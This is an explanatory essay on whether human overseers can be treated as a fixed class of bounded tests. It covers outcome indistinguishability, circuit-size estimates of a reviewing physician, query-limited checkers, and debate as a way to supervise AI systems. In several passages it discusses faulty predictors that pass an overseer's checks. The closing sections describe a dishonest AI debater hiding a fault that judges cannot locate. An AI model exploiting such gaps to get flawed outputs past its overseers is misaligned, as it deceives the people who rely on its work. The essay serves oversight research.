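# Whether human overseers can be modelled as a fixed class of bounded tests

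## What it means for a person to belong to a class of tests

Medicine, lending and criminal justice use computer programs called *predictors*, functions that assign each case a probability that some outcome occurs, such as a patient surviving five years or a borrower repaying a loan. An *overseer* is a person who examines a system's outputs and decides whether to accept them. Computer scientists have proved that, for a stated collection of tests, one can build a predictor whose simulated outcomes no test in the collection can tell apart from real ones. This guarantee applies to a human overseer only if that person behaves like one of the tests, which is a claim about people that no theorem about predictors can prove.

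The guarantee concerns outcomes because nobody sees the correct probabilities. Each patient either survives five years or does not, and this can be observed only once. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, point out that one can sometimes sort people into a few types and count how often the outcome occurs in each, but this fails when the record is so detailed (a whole genome, say) that no two people are of the same type. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, likewise note that the true probabilities are accessible only through outcomes, so an observer cannot directly measure how close a prediction is to the truth. Comparing real outcomes with simulated ones avoids this problem.

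The comparison works as follows. Take a case x at random from the population, together with its real outcome y, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if not. For the simulated version, keep the same case but replace y by the toss of a coin that lands 1 with probability p(x), the predictor's number for that case. Call the result ŷ. A *test*, or distinguisher, is a procedure that takes a case and an outcome and returns yes or no, possibly with some randomness of its own. Its *advantage* is the difference between how often it returns yes on real outcomes and on simulated ones:

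advantage of A = | Pr[A(x, y) = yes] − Pr[A(x, ŷ) = yes] |

A *test class* is the set of tests that a guarantee covers. A predictor has *outcome indistinguishability* for a class, up to a small number ε, if no test in the class has an advantage above ε. With ε = 0.01, a test that returns yes on 40% of real files must return yes on between 39% and 41% of simulated ones. Only the difference between the two rates matters, whereas in the older literature on testing forecasters a yes is a mark of approval. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026), in *Agnostic Learning by Imitating*, trace outcome indistinguishability back to Turing's imitation game, in which a machine succeeds if an interrogator cannot tell it from a human.

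Suppose half of all patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no test in the class can tell them apart better than chance. A predictor that outputs one half for every patient then satisfies the definition, even though that is no patient's true probability of survival. Dwork and colleagues consider this correct, because an observer with those limits cannot distinguish the outcomes from random ones.

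### The medical board

Dwork and colleagues explain their definition with a medical board that audits a program for predicting five-year survival. The board receives historical patient files, each with an outcome that either actually happened or was drawn at random according to the program's prediction. At the lowest level of access, the board sees only the files and outcomes. At higher levels, it also sees the program's prediction for each file, then can query the program about patients outside the sample, and finally can read the code. At every level, the definition requires that the board be unable to distinguish files with real outcomes from files with simulated ones.

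Dwork and colleagues apply their mathematics to a medical board in one sentence: "We can view the medical board as a distinguisher". Their definition covers every test in the class, but the board is a group of physicians with training, habits and memories, so treating it as one of those tests is an assumption, which is examined here. They offer the board as a colloquial illustration, and their theorems do not depend on the assumption, but a hospital could rely on those theorems only if the assumption were true of its own board.

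The illustration needs some care because the board reads a stack of files, while the basic definition concerns a single file. Dwork and colleagues extend the definition to m files with a standard argument, which replaces the real outcomes with simulated ones, one file at a time. If the board can tell the first stack from the last with some advantage, at least one of the m replacements must contribute at least 1/m of that advantage. So if no single-file test has an advantage above ε/m, no test on m files has one above ε. To limit a board that reads 200 files to an advantage of 0.05, the single-file bound has to be 0.00025. The argument also requires the class to contain the single-file test "put this file among 199 others and ask the board", which makes belonging to the class a stronger condition than it sounds.

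### From a test to a correlation

When the board sees only files and outcomes, the definition reduces to something simpler. For a test A, let f(x) be the change in its chance of returning yes when the outcome on the file changes from 0 to 1:

f(x) = Pr[A(x, 1) = yes] − Pr[A(x, 0) = yes]

Now fix a case x and suppose the outcome is 1 with probability r. The test returns yes with probability Pr[A(x, 0) = yes] + r·f(x). For real outcomes r is the true chance, q(x); for simulated ones it is p(x). Subtract one from the other and f(x)(q(x) − p(x)) remains. Averaging over cases gives

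advantage of A = | E[f(x)(q(x) − p(x))] | = | E[f(x)(y − p(x))] |

where the last step uses only the fact that y averages q(x) on cases like x. Hu, Peale and Reingold (2022), in *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability*, prove this for randomised tests too. So a test's advantage is the correlation between a function of the case and the predictor's error. *Multiaccuracy* is the property that the predictor's errors are nearly uncorrelated, in this sense, with every function in a class. For tests that do not see the predictions, outcome indistinguishability and multiaccuracy are the same requirement.

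The reduction shows that the only part of an overseer's behaviour that matters is how their answer depends on the outcome. For example, a physician who objects to every file of a heavy smoker, whatever happened to the smoker, has f(x) = 0 on those files and gains no advantage from them.

A program can also pass at a small ε despite a serious fault. The advantage of the test "the patient is in group S and the outcome is 1" is the program's average error within S multiplied by the share of patients who belong to S. If the program overstates survival by 30 percentage points for a group that makes up 2% of patients, the advantage is 0.006, and the program passes at ε = 0.01. Dwork and colleagues therefore state multiaccuracy for groups as a bound on the error within each group, which requires a smaller ε for rarer groups.

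### A fault that no order-blind test can find

A small example, adapted from Casacuberta and colleagues, shows what happens when the overseer lies outside the class. Each case is a string of n fair and independent bits. The real outcome is the last bit. The predictor outputs the first bit, as a flat 0 or 1. The class consists of all tests that ignore the order of the bits, so that their answer can depend only on how many ones the string contains and on the outcome. For n = 3, the cases sort themselves like this:

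| Ones in the string | Strings | Predictions (first bit) | Real outcomes (last bit) | Errors (outcome minus prediction) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 100, 010, 001 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | −1, 0, +1 |
| 2 | 110, 101, 011 | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1 | −1, 0, +1 |
| 3 | 111 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An order-blind test treats all strings in a row alike, so it multiplies the errors in that row by the same number, and they cancel. This holds for strings of any length, because swapping the first and last bits leaves f(x) and the probability of the string unchanged but reverses the sign of the error. The correlation therefore equals its own negative, so it is zero, and every order-blind test has an advantage of exactly 0.

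Suppose a person now reads the last bit and checks whether the outcome matches it. The two always match on real files, but only half the time on simulated files, because the first bit agrees with the last only by chance. The person's advantage is 1/2, and half the predictions are wrong. No test could do better, since Hu and colleagues show that an advantage never exceeds the predictor's average absolute error, which here is also 1/2.

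The person wins by distinguishing strings that order-blind tests cannot, not by being cleverer. Reading the last bit takes almost no computation, whereas some order-blind tests perform arbitrarily difficult computations on the number of ones. But order-blind tests divide the 2ⁿ strings into only n + 1 groups, and no amount of computing power lets them tell apart strings in the same group. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) builds a general theory of oversight on this idea. It characterises an evaluator by the inputs the evaluator cannot tell apart, and examines what oversight cannot certify regardless of the gap in capability.

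An order-blind board that also sees the predictions can catch this crude predictor by checking whether the outcome equals the prediction, which holds for every simulated file but only half the real ones. It cannot catch a better predictor that outputs the fraction of ones in the string. Among strings with k ones out of n, the last bit is 1 in exactly k/n of them, so no order-blind test can distinguish real from simulated outcomes, even if it uses the prediction. The person who reads the last bit still has an advantage of 1/2 − 1/(2n), or 0.495 for strings of 100 bits.

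### Undetectable is not the same as correct

Casacuberta and colleagues describe the first-bit predictor and its relatives as essentially random guesses. The predictor's average squared error is 0.5, which is worse than the 0.25 from always answering one half. Yet its guarantee against order-blind tests is perfect. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge the general point that their constructions can yield an incorrect model that efficient inspection does not detect.

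The smaller the class, the less an overseer learns from the guarantee, and even a true guarantee can be almost uninformative. If every test in the class ignores the outcome, f is always zero and every predictor passes. If the only test is "the outcome is 1", a program that gives every patient the average survival rate passes. Gopalan and Hu make a related observation about calibration, which requires, for example, that about 60% of the cases given a prediction of 60% turn out positive. Predicting the average for everyone meets that requirement perfectly but gives no information about any individual. Hu and colleagues construct a class whose tests reject everything in one half of the population, and the candidate predictors differ only in that half, so they all pass.

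At the other extreme, if the class contains all possible tests, a predictor passes only if its average error is small, because the best test's advantage then equals that error. This guarantee would cover any person who works from the same records, but meeting it amounts to learning the truth. The size of the predictor one needs also grows with the power of the tests, which is a reason to keep the class small. Hu and colleagues defend keeping it small on purpose. For a self-driving car, a detector with an average error of 0.2 but an advantage of only 0.01 on the tests that matter (such as whether there is a pedestrian) can be preferable to one that scores 0.1 on both. That seems right when a designer chooses the tests to represent the harms worth avoiding, but it does not apply to an overseer, whose questions the designer did not choose.

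### Three readings of "fits the class"

To say that a person fits a class of tests can mean three different things, and it helps to give them names.

*Equality* means that some test in the class returns yes with the same probability as the person on every file and every outcome. The guarantee then applies without modification to the person.

*Closeness* means that some test in the class approximates the person's f. If that test's f differs from the person's by δ on average over the cases, the person's advantage is at most ε + δ. When δ is much larger than ε, tightening the predictor further hardly reduces this bound. For example, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, the person may have an advantage of 0.11, and reducing ε to zero would lower the bound only to 0.1.

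*Coverage* means that whenever every test in the class has a negligible advantage, so does the person. The person doesn't have to resemble any of the tests. An overseer who answers no exactly where some test returns yes, and yes where it returns no, disagrees with that test on every file but has the same advantage, because f has only changed sign. Coverage also holds for an overseer who picks one of the tests at random each morning. More generally, if the person's f is a weighted sum of the tests' functions, and the absolute values of the weights add up to W, the person's advantage is at most Wε.

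A guarantee needs coverage. Equality ensures coverage outright and closeness ensures it approximately, but the guarantee may still hold when either fails. For example, a psychologist could show that people do not reason like any test in the class without showing that they can catch the predictor.

This leniency has a limit. If there are finitely many cases and a person's f is not a weighted sum of the tests' functions, some predictor will give the person an advantage and every test in the class an advantage of exactly zero. One can build such a predictor by arranging its errors along the part of f that the tests leave out. This applies to the reader of the last bit, because any sum of order-blind functions is also order-blind.

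Coverage has to hold for every predictor the guarantee is meant to include, so a trial with one predictor can mislead. For example, on strings of three or more bits, an overseer who checks the outcome against the second bit has no advantage against a predictor that outputs the first bit, and so looks like a member of the order-blind class. But order-blind tests also cannot detect a predictor that outputs the second bit, and against that predictor the same overseer has an advantage of 1/2.

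Coverage is the hardest of the three to check directly because it involves predictors that nobody has built yet. Equality and closeness are easier to study because they concern how the person answers on a given population of cases, and one can try to establish them with a model of the overseer. The model has to work for people who know things the record omits, contradict themselves, repeat the same mistakes, change their standards, and are influenced by the material they are judging.

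## People as circuits of bounded size

One could try to cover every overseer, without studying any particular one, by making the test class large enough to contain them all. The usual candidate is the class of all circuits up to some size. A *circuit* is a fixed network of gates, and its *size* is the number of gates. Each gate is an elementary operation, such as AND or NOT, that turns one or two bits into one. A circuit has no loops and takes inputs of a single length, so its size limits how much work it can do on a file.

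The argument for this choice is that a review of limited length is a finite physical process, so a circuit of some size s can simulate it. A guarantee against all circuits of size s therefore covers the person doing the review. Such a guarantee is available because Dwork and colleagues proved that a suitable predictor exists however complicated the real source of the outcomes may be. If all this is right, we can know that an overseer fits the class without using psychology.

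The argument that a person can be modelled as a member of the class is fairly sound, under certain conditions. But the guarantee is not available, at least in any form a hospital could use, because establishing it for a class large enough to be sure of containing a physician would take more patient data than anyone could realistically collect.

### From a person to a number of gates

The finite process has to include everything the reviewer uses during the hour, such as software, reference books and colleagues. It also has to take the same input as the test. If a physician remembers the patient, no circuit of any size that takes only the file and the outcome can reproduce what the physician does with that memory.

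With those conditions met, *some* circuit simulates the reviewer, but this claim has almost no content, because a lookup table is enough to satisfy it. For a file of 1,000 bits, one could list every possible file with each of the two outcomes, record the reviewer's answer for each entry, and build a circuit that looks up the answer. It would need something like 2¹⁰⁰⁰ gates, or about 10³⁰¹. This works for any reviewer whose answer depends only on the file and the outcome, even one who is not a physical process. Physical limits on the reviewer matter only because they reduce s from 10³⁰¹ to a useful size, so the claim's value depends on the estimate of s.

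People also answer the same question differently on different days, whereas a circuit always gives the same answer. This does not affect coverage, because we can treat a person's randomness as extra input bits. The person's advantage is an average over the settings of those bits, so at least one setting does at least as well as the average. Fixing the bits at that setting gives an ordinary circuit with at least the same advantage.

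The most useful published figure for the circuit's size comes from Carlsmith (2020), who interviewed more than 30 experts and compared several methods of estimation for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (additions, multiplications and the like) a second are enough to perform tasks as well as the brain. He finds 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ are needed. He describes the calculations as back-of-the-envelope. He also assumes without argument that a sufficiently powerful computer can perform any cognitive task a brain can, so his estimate cannot support that assumption.

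At 10¹⁵ operations a second, a reviewer's brain performs 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations in a one-hour review. Each operation consists of many simple logical ones, so if we assume a round figure of 10,000 gates per operation, the reviewer becomes a circuit of about 3.6 × 10²² gates. The true number could be higher even if Carlsmith is right about the brain, because he assumes adequate memory and communication, and a circuit needs gates for these too. Tools can also supply most of the computation. Carlsmith rates the Fugaku supercomputer at about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, so an hour of its time supplies about 400 times as much computation as the reviewer's brain does.

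Carlsmith estimates what it takes to perform *as well as* a brain, not what it takes to give the same answers as a particular physician, and two equally good physicians can notice different faults. That difference would matter for equality or closeness, but coverage only requires that some circuit of size s catch the same predictors about as well, by any method.

### Why "polynomial size" does not describe a person

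Complexity theorists often state guarantees against all *polynomial-size* circuits. The term refers to a family of circuits, one for each input length n, in which the number of gates stays below nᵏ for some fixed power k and all large n. A physician who reads 1,000-bit files supplies only one member of such a family. We can complete the family with circuits that always answer no at every other length, and the result has polynomial size. But it would still have polynomial size if the lookup table with 10³⁰¹ gates took the physician's place. Counting people as polynomial-size circuits therefore puts no limit on their size at 1,000 bits. The corresponding guarantee gives no assurance at that length either, because it limits the tests' advantage only beyond some unspecified length.

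A polynomial can also be larger than an exponential at realistic lengths. At n = 1,000, the polynomial n¹⁰ is 10³⁰, while the exponential 2^(n/100) is about 1,000. The exponential doesn't become larger until n reaches around 14,000 bits. Dwork and colleagues avoid this problem for most of their results by stating them for a specific value of s.

A thesis from cognitive science seems like it could give the word more content. Frixione (2001), in *Tractable Competence*, and van Rooij (2008), in *The Tractable Cognition Thesis*, hold that human cognitive capacities are confined to functions that one can compute with realistic resources. The thesis is meant to rule out theories that attribute other capacities to people, such as one that would take longer than the age of the universe on ordinary inputs.

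Many researchers take "realistic resources" to mean polynomial time. Van Rooij argues that this is too strict and could exclude true theories. She proposes *fixed-parameter tractability* instead, which allows the running time to grow explosively with a quantity that stays small in practice, as long as it grows only polynomially with everything else. For example, suppose some pairs among 200 files contradict each other, and a reviewer wants to remove at most 5 files so that no contradiction remains. This kind of problem is intractable in general but easy when few files need removing. Trying every set of 5 files would mean checking about 2.5 billion sets. But at least one file from each contradictory pair has to go, so the reviewer can take one remaining pair at a time and try removing each of its files, which gives at most 2⁵ = 32 sequences of removals.

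One objection to the thesis is that a running time of n¹⁰⁰ is polynomial but impractical, so the mathematical boundary does not match what brains can do. Allowing fixed parameters accommodates exponentials that stay small, but does not exclude n¹⁰⁰. Another objection is that people use rules of thumb, so a theory may correctly describe the problem they are trying to solve even though nobody could solve it exactly. Defenders can answer that the thesis concerns the function people actually compute, which is then the rule of thumb. That seems right, but it means the thesis rules out fewer theories. A third objection, that brains are parallel and do not resemble a step-by-step computer, is weaker, because a million processors make a computation at most a million times faster, which makes little difference when the running time is exponential.

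The difficulty is more basic for an overseer, because the thesis concerns how the resources a capacity requires grow as inputs get longer. A hospital might use it to estimate how much more work a physician needs to do when the files double in length, but it does not give a value of s for files of today's length or rule out any function at that length. The estimate from physics is still the only one available.

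### The size of the predictor

Dwork and colleagues build their predictor by repeated correction. Start with p(x) = 1/2 for every case. If some test in the class has an advantage above ε, let Δ be that advantage with its sign, and let f(x) be, as before, the change in the test's answer when the outcome on the file changes from 0 to 1. Replace p(x) by

p(x) + (Δ/2)·f(x)

and cut the result off at 0 and 1. Then look for another test that succeeds against the new predictor, and stop when there is none.

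The process has to stop because each correction brings the predictor closer to the true probabilities q(x). The average of (q(x) − p(x))² falls by at least

Δ·E[f(x)(q(x) − p(x))] − (Δ²/4)·E[f(x)²]

The first expectation equals Δ, and f(x)² is at most 1, so the fall is at least 3Δ²/4, which exceeds 3ε²/4. A predictor that always outputs 1/2 starts with an average squared distance of at most 1/4. There can therefore be at most 1/(3ε²) corrections, or 33 when ε = 0.1. (Dwork and colleagues bound the starting distance by 1, which is simpler and gives 133.)

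Each correction adds two copies of the successful test to the predictor, one for each outcome, and some arithmetic. If the arithmetic takes no more gates than the test, a correction adds at most 3s gates, and the final predictor has at most s/ε² gates, up to a constant factor for rounding. These bounds hold for tests that see the case and the outcome, and for tests that see the prediction as well.

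At ε = 0.1 the predictor may thus need 100 times as much computation for one patient as the reviewer does. With Carlsmith's range for the brain, and his figure for Fugaku, the costs are:

| Brain's operations per second | Operations in a one-hour review | Operations per prediction | Time per prediction on Fugaku |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ | 9 seconds |
| 10¹⁵ | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ | 3.6 × 10²⁰ | 15 minutes |
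| 10¹⁷ | 3.6 × 10²⁰ | 3.6 × 10²² | 25 hours |
| 10²¹ | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁶ | 28 years |

A quarter of an hour on a billion-dollar machine is expensive for one patient, but not absurd. The computing time rises quickly if the reviewer reads many files in the hour, because the bound for each file must be tighter. To keep the advantage on a stack of 200 files below 0.1, ε must be 0.0005, so the factor of 100 becomes 4 million. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, each prediction would then take Fugaku more than a year.

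### When the reviewer can query the program

The predictor's size grows much faster when the reviewer may query it about patients outside the sample. A test that uses only the prediction for the patient at hand can reuse the number the predictor already computes. But if the test queries the predictor about q other patients, each correction has to include separate copies of the current predictor to compute those predictions. Every correction then multiplies the size by about 2q + 1 instead of adding to it. Dwork and colleagues obtain a bound of s times q to the power O(1/ε²).

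With 33 corrections and one query, the recurrence allows a predictor about 10¹⁶ times the size of the reviewer. With ten queries, the factor is about 10⁴⁴, and the predictor could have more gates than the Earth has atoms.

Dwork and colleagues give evidence that some of this explosion is unavoidable. Their proof uses cliques, groups of people in a network who all know one another. To count the cliques of size k, one can take each person in turn, count the cliques of size k − 1 among that person's acquaintances, add up the results and divide by k. Suppose the outcomes in one part of the population encode counts of small cliques, and the outcomes in the next part encode counts of slightly larger ones. A predictor that passes the tests on the first part must get the small counts mostly right. A test can then query the predictor for those counts and use them to check the larger ones. Repeating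 this forces the predictor to solve harder and harder problems, although each test does little computation of its own.

If counting large cliques is as hard as experts believe, then no fixed polynomial in the tests' size and 1/ε is enough. The theorem applies at ε = 1/(100k), which is about 0.003 even for triangles, so it does not show that the factor of 10⁴⁴ is necessary at ε = 0.1. It also shows that s no longer measures the power of a reviewer with query access, because the reviewer can use the program's computation as well as their own.

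Reading the code raises a similar problem. Dwork and colleagues prove that the bound of order s/ε² still holds when the size of the tests does not grow with the length of the code. A reviewer modelled as a circuit does not meet that condition, even with only an hour to read, because a person can follow a reference to any page. A circuit has fixed wiring and reads the same places in every program, so it can follow such references only if it is wired to every page. Its size then grows with the code, and the exponential bound applies again.

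### Existence, data and search

These bounds concern whether a predictor exists. They do not provide a way to find it, and there are two further obstacles to doing so.

One difficulty is the amount of data needed. Dwork and colleagues show that about log(N)/ε⁴ examples suffice for a class of N tests, apart from a term for the chance of failure. The logarithm of the number of circuits with s gates is roughly s log s, which is about 2 × 10²⁴ for the physician of 3.6 × 10²² gates. At ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 2 × 10²⁸ patient files, but only about 10¹¹ people have ever lived.

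The formula is an upper bound, so the true requirement may be smaller. Hu and colleagues replace log N with the class's *fat-shattering dimension*, roughly the largest number of cases on which the tests can produce every pattern of answers by a clear margin, and they prove a matching lower bound for the hardest populations. This dimension is still enormous for circuits, because a circuit can store a list of files and the answer for each, using about 1,000 gates per 1,000-bit file. Circuits with 3.6 × 10²² gates can therefore produce every pattern of answers on about 10¹⁹ files.

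The same calculation reveals a deeper problem, which is that a circuit of size s could store a file for every person who has ever lived. That would take about 10¹⁴ gates, a few billionths of s. If the population consists of actual patients with distinct files, the class therefore contains every possible test on them. A program can then pass only if its predictions are within ε of the true probabilities on average, which is the demand that outcome indistinguishability was meant to relax. It is also no longer surprising that a suitable predictor exists, since a table of everyone's true probability would do.

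The other difficulty is search. In each round of the construction, someone must find a successful test or establish that none exists. Trying every circuit is infeasible when the logarithm of their number is 10²⁴. Dwork and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, for arbitrary classes, the search is as hard as *agnostic learning*, which means finding the rule in a class that best fits the data when none need fit perfectly. Researchers consider this problem very hard in general. More structured classes have efficient learning methods, so the search may be feasible for them, but the argument from physical finiteness doesn't show that the class has any such structure. A developer who has looked for a successful size-s test and failed has learned only about the tests they tried, which are a negligible fraction of the class.

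### Tests that exist but that nobody can write down

Suppose a list contains the 10,000 patients whose survival the program most overstates. The test "the patient is on this list, and the outcome is 1" is a small circuit that already exists, but nobody can write it down because nobody knows who belongs on the list. A class of circuits contains such tests because it is *non-uniform*, meaning that membership depends only on the number of gates, and a circuit may have any information built into it, however hard that information was to find. A *uniform* algorithm, by contrast, is a single finite program that handles inputs of every length.

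Rogaway's *Formalizing Human Ignorance* (2007) discusses hash functions, which compress long strings into short ones of fixed length. There are more long strings than short ones, so two strings must share the same hash, which is called a collision. A short, efficient program that prints such a pair must therefore exist, and people who call a hash function collision-resistant mean that nobody *knows* such a program. Requiring one uniform program for all output lengths solves the problem for an infinite family of hash functions, but not for a single function in use. Similarly, polynomial size does not describe a single person reading files of one length.

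Bernstein and Lange (2013), in *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete*, found the same gap in standard definitions of security. Under a common definition, a cipher has 128-bit security if no algorithm running in time up to 2¹²⁸ breaks it with high probability. They present evidence that much faster algorithms exist for AES-128 and other widely used systems. These algorithms do not threaten users, because finding them would take more computation than the conventional attack, but the definition does not count that computation. Koblitz and Menezes (2012), in *Another look at non-uniformity*, conclude that the non-uniform model is "unnatural and undesirable" for security proofs meant to guide practice.

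Yet built-in information is sometimes obtainable. The course notes *Non Uniform Computation* describe attacks on a method of key exchange in which many users shared one fixed prime number. The attackers did a large computation on that prime in advance and could then break individual exchanges quickly. A physician's training is also a long computation done in advance, and it isn't counted in the hour the physician spends on a review. So a model of people has to allow some built-in information, but the class of all size-s circuits is too broad because it allows every kind.

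That error has different consequences for the two uses of a test class. If a predictor passes every size-s test, it also passes the physician's, and the surplus tests do no harm. But a developer's proof that every bad predictor fails some size-s test gives no reason to expect a physician to notice a bad one, because the test that catches it may be the list nobody can write.

Rogaway's remedy is to show explicitly how anyone with the means to break a protocol can use them to find a collision, rather than to assert that an attacker does or does not exist. He notes that these means may be a device its owner does not understand, or "a brain in your head that does some task well".

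The correction step of Dwork and colleagues already has this form. Suppose a particular physician can tell a program's outcomes from real ones with an advantage Δ. The physician sees each file once with outcome 1 and once with outcome 0, and f(x) is the difference between the two answers. Adding (Δ/2)·f(x) to the prediction reduces its average squared distance from the true probabilities by at least 3Δ²/4. This requires no choice of s and no search through circuits. By a standard bound, about 740 real files are enough to estimate how often one physician says yes to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence.

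This version requires the physician to judge the second copy of a file without being swayed by the first, and to judge new patients as they judged the old ones. The corrected program also has to consult the physician about every new patient, twice for each correction, which could mean 66 hours of review for one prediction at ε = 0.1. This version also covers only the people who have taken part. But on a fixed population, and apart from sampling error, physicians working from the files alone can catch and correct the program with an advantage above 0.1 at most 33 times in total, no matter how many of them try, because every correction reduces the same initial distance of at most 1/4.

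## People as checkers with a limited number of questions

A reviewer can be modelled as limited in how much they see rather than in how much they can compute. Such a reviewer has a limited number of *queries*, each a single question put to a record, a person or a system, but no limit on what they do with the answers. A reviewer who has seen only ten bits of a file cannot react to the rest of it, however clever they are.

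Limiting the number of questions makes the test class far smaller. A reviewer who reads at most ten bits of a 1,000-bit file and its outcome, choosing each bit based on the earlier ones, can be represented as a tree with at most 1,023 questions and 1,024 verdicts. There are at most 1,001¹⁰²³ × 2¹⁰²⁴ such trees, and the logarithm of that number is about 7,800. In Dwork and colleagues' formula, the number of files needed grows with this logarithm, and about 80 million are enough to keep every such reviewer's advantage below 0.1, compared with 2 × 10²⁸ for the class of all physician-sized circuits. Each further question doubles the requirement, so twenty questions require 80 billion files, close to the number of people who have ever lived.

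People can read more than twenty bits of a file. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) puts reading speed at 28 to 45 bits a second, so a physician can read a 1,000-bit file in about half a minute, and a query budget large enough to allow that rules nothing out. A query budget fits a person better when each question takes real work, such as phoning a clinic or redoing a calculation. What a few answers can then establish depends on how the reviewer picks the questions and whether anyone helps.

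### Spot checks

Suppose a claim consists of J requirements and is false because exactly one of them fails. A reviewer who checks one requirement at random finds the failure with probability 1/J. Checking b different requirements finds it with probability b/J. If the reviewer may repeat requirements, n random checks all miss the failure with probability (1 − 1/J)ⁿ. With J = 50, at least a 95% chance of finding the failure takes 48 checks without repeats, or 149 if repeats are allowed.

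Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculate how confident a reviewer should be in a text that passes a spot check. They consider a text of n claims that is equally likely to be entirely correct or to contain f false claims. If 2 of 10 claims are false, a check of 5 misses both with probability 0.22, and a text that passes is correct with probability 0.82. If 2 of 80 are false, the same check misses both with probability 0.88, and a pass raises the probability that the text is correct only from 0.50 to 0.53. Padding a text with true statements therefore makes it more likely to pass, but makes a pass weaker evidence that it is correct. To be 80% sure after a pass, the reviewer has to check 5 claims out of 10 but 40 out of 80. The evidence weakens much less if the number of false claims grows in proportion to the text.

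Bańka and Chudziak also ran simulated checks on texts assembled from labelled claims, and the results closely matched the formulas. The simulation looked up each claim's label instead of asking anyone to judge it, so it confirms the sampling arithmetic but doesn't show how well people check.

### How few bits a debate needs

Checking at random is a poor way to find a single fault in a large body of material, and an opponent who knows where the fault lies can do much better. In *debate*, a proposed method for supervising AI systems, two systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines the *Debate Query Complexity* of a yes-or-no function as the fewest bits a judge must read, from the input and the transcript together, to decide correctly however the dishonest debater plays. The transcript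 can be any length, since only the bits the judge reads count. The idea of a judge who reads a few chosen places in a debate is older, and *Checking generalized debates with small space and randomness* (2012) traces it to Condon and colleagues.

Suppose a circuit with s gates computes the answer, and a debater called Alice says the answer is 0. She writes down the value of every gate. Her opponent, Bob, then names one gate whose value does not follow from the values she gave for its two inputs, or points to the final gate if she has written 1 there. The judge reads the name of the gate, which takes log₂ s bits, and then three more bits, for the gate and its inputs. If Alice is right, she can fill in every gate correctly, and Bob has nothing to name. If she is wrong, then somewhere between the true inputs and her false answer she must have miscalculated a gate. The judge therefore needs at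 most

log₂(s) + 3

bits, or 43 for a circuit with 10¹² gates. For the physician whose hour of work came to 3.6 × 10²² gates, the figure is 78.

The same method applies to the judge's own work. Earlier research had shown that debates with an efficient judge can decide every problem in *PSPACE*, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the input's length n, with no limit on time. However, that judge might have to read the whole transcript. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have Alice also write out the judge's computation, gate by gate, and let Bob name a faulty gate in it. Because the computation has polynomial size, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to log n. They also prove the converse. Across all possible runs, a judge who reads a·log₂ n bits can visit only about nᵃ places, so the debate can be cut to polynomial length and the judge's whole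 behaviour stored in a table of polynomial size. Debates with O(log n) queries therefore decide exactly what debates with an efficient judge decide, provided that both may use some built-in information for each input length.

The judge cannot use many fewer queries than this. If the answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge must be able to reach every bit, which takes at least log₂ n queries. Letting the judge choose queries at random and err a third of the time saves at most about three queries.

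Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a million-bit input, for which they say around 20 queries suffice however complex the problem is. That is optimistic, because 20 is log₂ of a million, which is the minimum. If the efficient judge's computation has n² gates, or 10¹² here, the construction uses 43 queries, which is still very few. The work shifts to Alice, who has to write out a trillion gate values, and to Bob, who has to find the wrong one. The theorem assumes that both have unlimited computing power.

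A reviewer limited to 78 bits is a weak test when working alone, but with two such debaters, the same reviewer can settle anything that a physician-sized circuit computes. So we can't determine which faults a reviewer can detect from their query budget unless we also know who is helping them.

### Whether a bit measures effort

Forty of the 43 bits are an address, which the judge only has to copy to know where to look. The judging itself concerns the other three. At the reading speeds above, all 43 bits take 1 to 1.5 seconds. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) describes a slower estimate by Zheng and Meister, who surveyed tasks such as typing and perception and found that people make about 10 bits' worth of distinctions that affect the outcome each second. That figure is contested, but even at that rate the judge's work would take about 4 seconds.

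This is believable for logic gates. Anyone who knows that a gate is an AND gate can see that an output of 0 is wrong for inputs of 1 and 1, without looking at the rest of the circuit. Arguments in ordinary language can rarely be split into pieces that can be checked separately like this. To decide whether a surgeon's note supports the statement that a patient had recovered, a judge may need the rest of the file, some knowledge of the operation and a sense of how surgeons write, so a one-bit verdict could take an hour of work.

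The number of bits doesn't fully determine effort, even in very simple tasks. In *Human information processing in complex networks* (2019), people pressed keys in response to a sequence of stimuli. Each extra bit of surprise slowed them by 32 milliseconds, as a bit-counting theory would predict. But their reaction times also depended on the structure of the network that generated the sequence, even after the analysis accounted for the sequence's information.

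Ought (2020), a research organisation, tested the most important assumption here, that a person can judge one step of an argument without seeing the others. It broke arguments about a text into small trees of claims, showed each participant a single step, and asked how likely the claim was given the evidence beneath it. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) reports that judges in such experiments flagged some invalid arguments, but that their verdicts on single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

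Showing the judge everything does not guarantee a good verdict either. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific topics, choosing judges so that about half began with a mistaken general belief. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. Reading a debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while listening to a single adviser, who might be arguing for the wrong answer, did not help. The judges who read debates had seen far more than 43 bits and were still wrong about two times in five. The debates had no step in which an opponent isolates one checkable fault, so the experiment doesn't test the theorem, but it does suggest that reliable verdicts would depend mostly on such a step.

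### When the opponent cannot find the fault

The assumption that Bob can name the faulty gate is a strong one. A dishonest debater may produce an argument with a mistake that nobody of comparable ability can locate. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) give a protocol in which Bob only has to understand how the argument fits together.

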